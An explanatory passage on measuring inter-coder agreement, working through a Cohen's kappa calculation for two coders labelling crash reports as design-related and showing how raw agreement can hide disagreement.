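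Researchers can measure how well coders agree, but raw agreement is misleading when one answer is common. Say two people each read 100 crash reports and label 20 as design-related. They agree on 80 reports, which sounds good. But if each had applied the labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on about 68. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, removes this chance agreement:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

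A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, at least one coder chose "design-related" for 30 reports, but both did for only 10. Reporting only that 20 per cent of crashes had a design cause would hide that the coders disagreed on 20 of those 30 reports.
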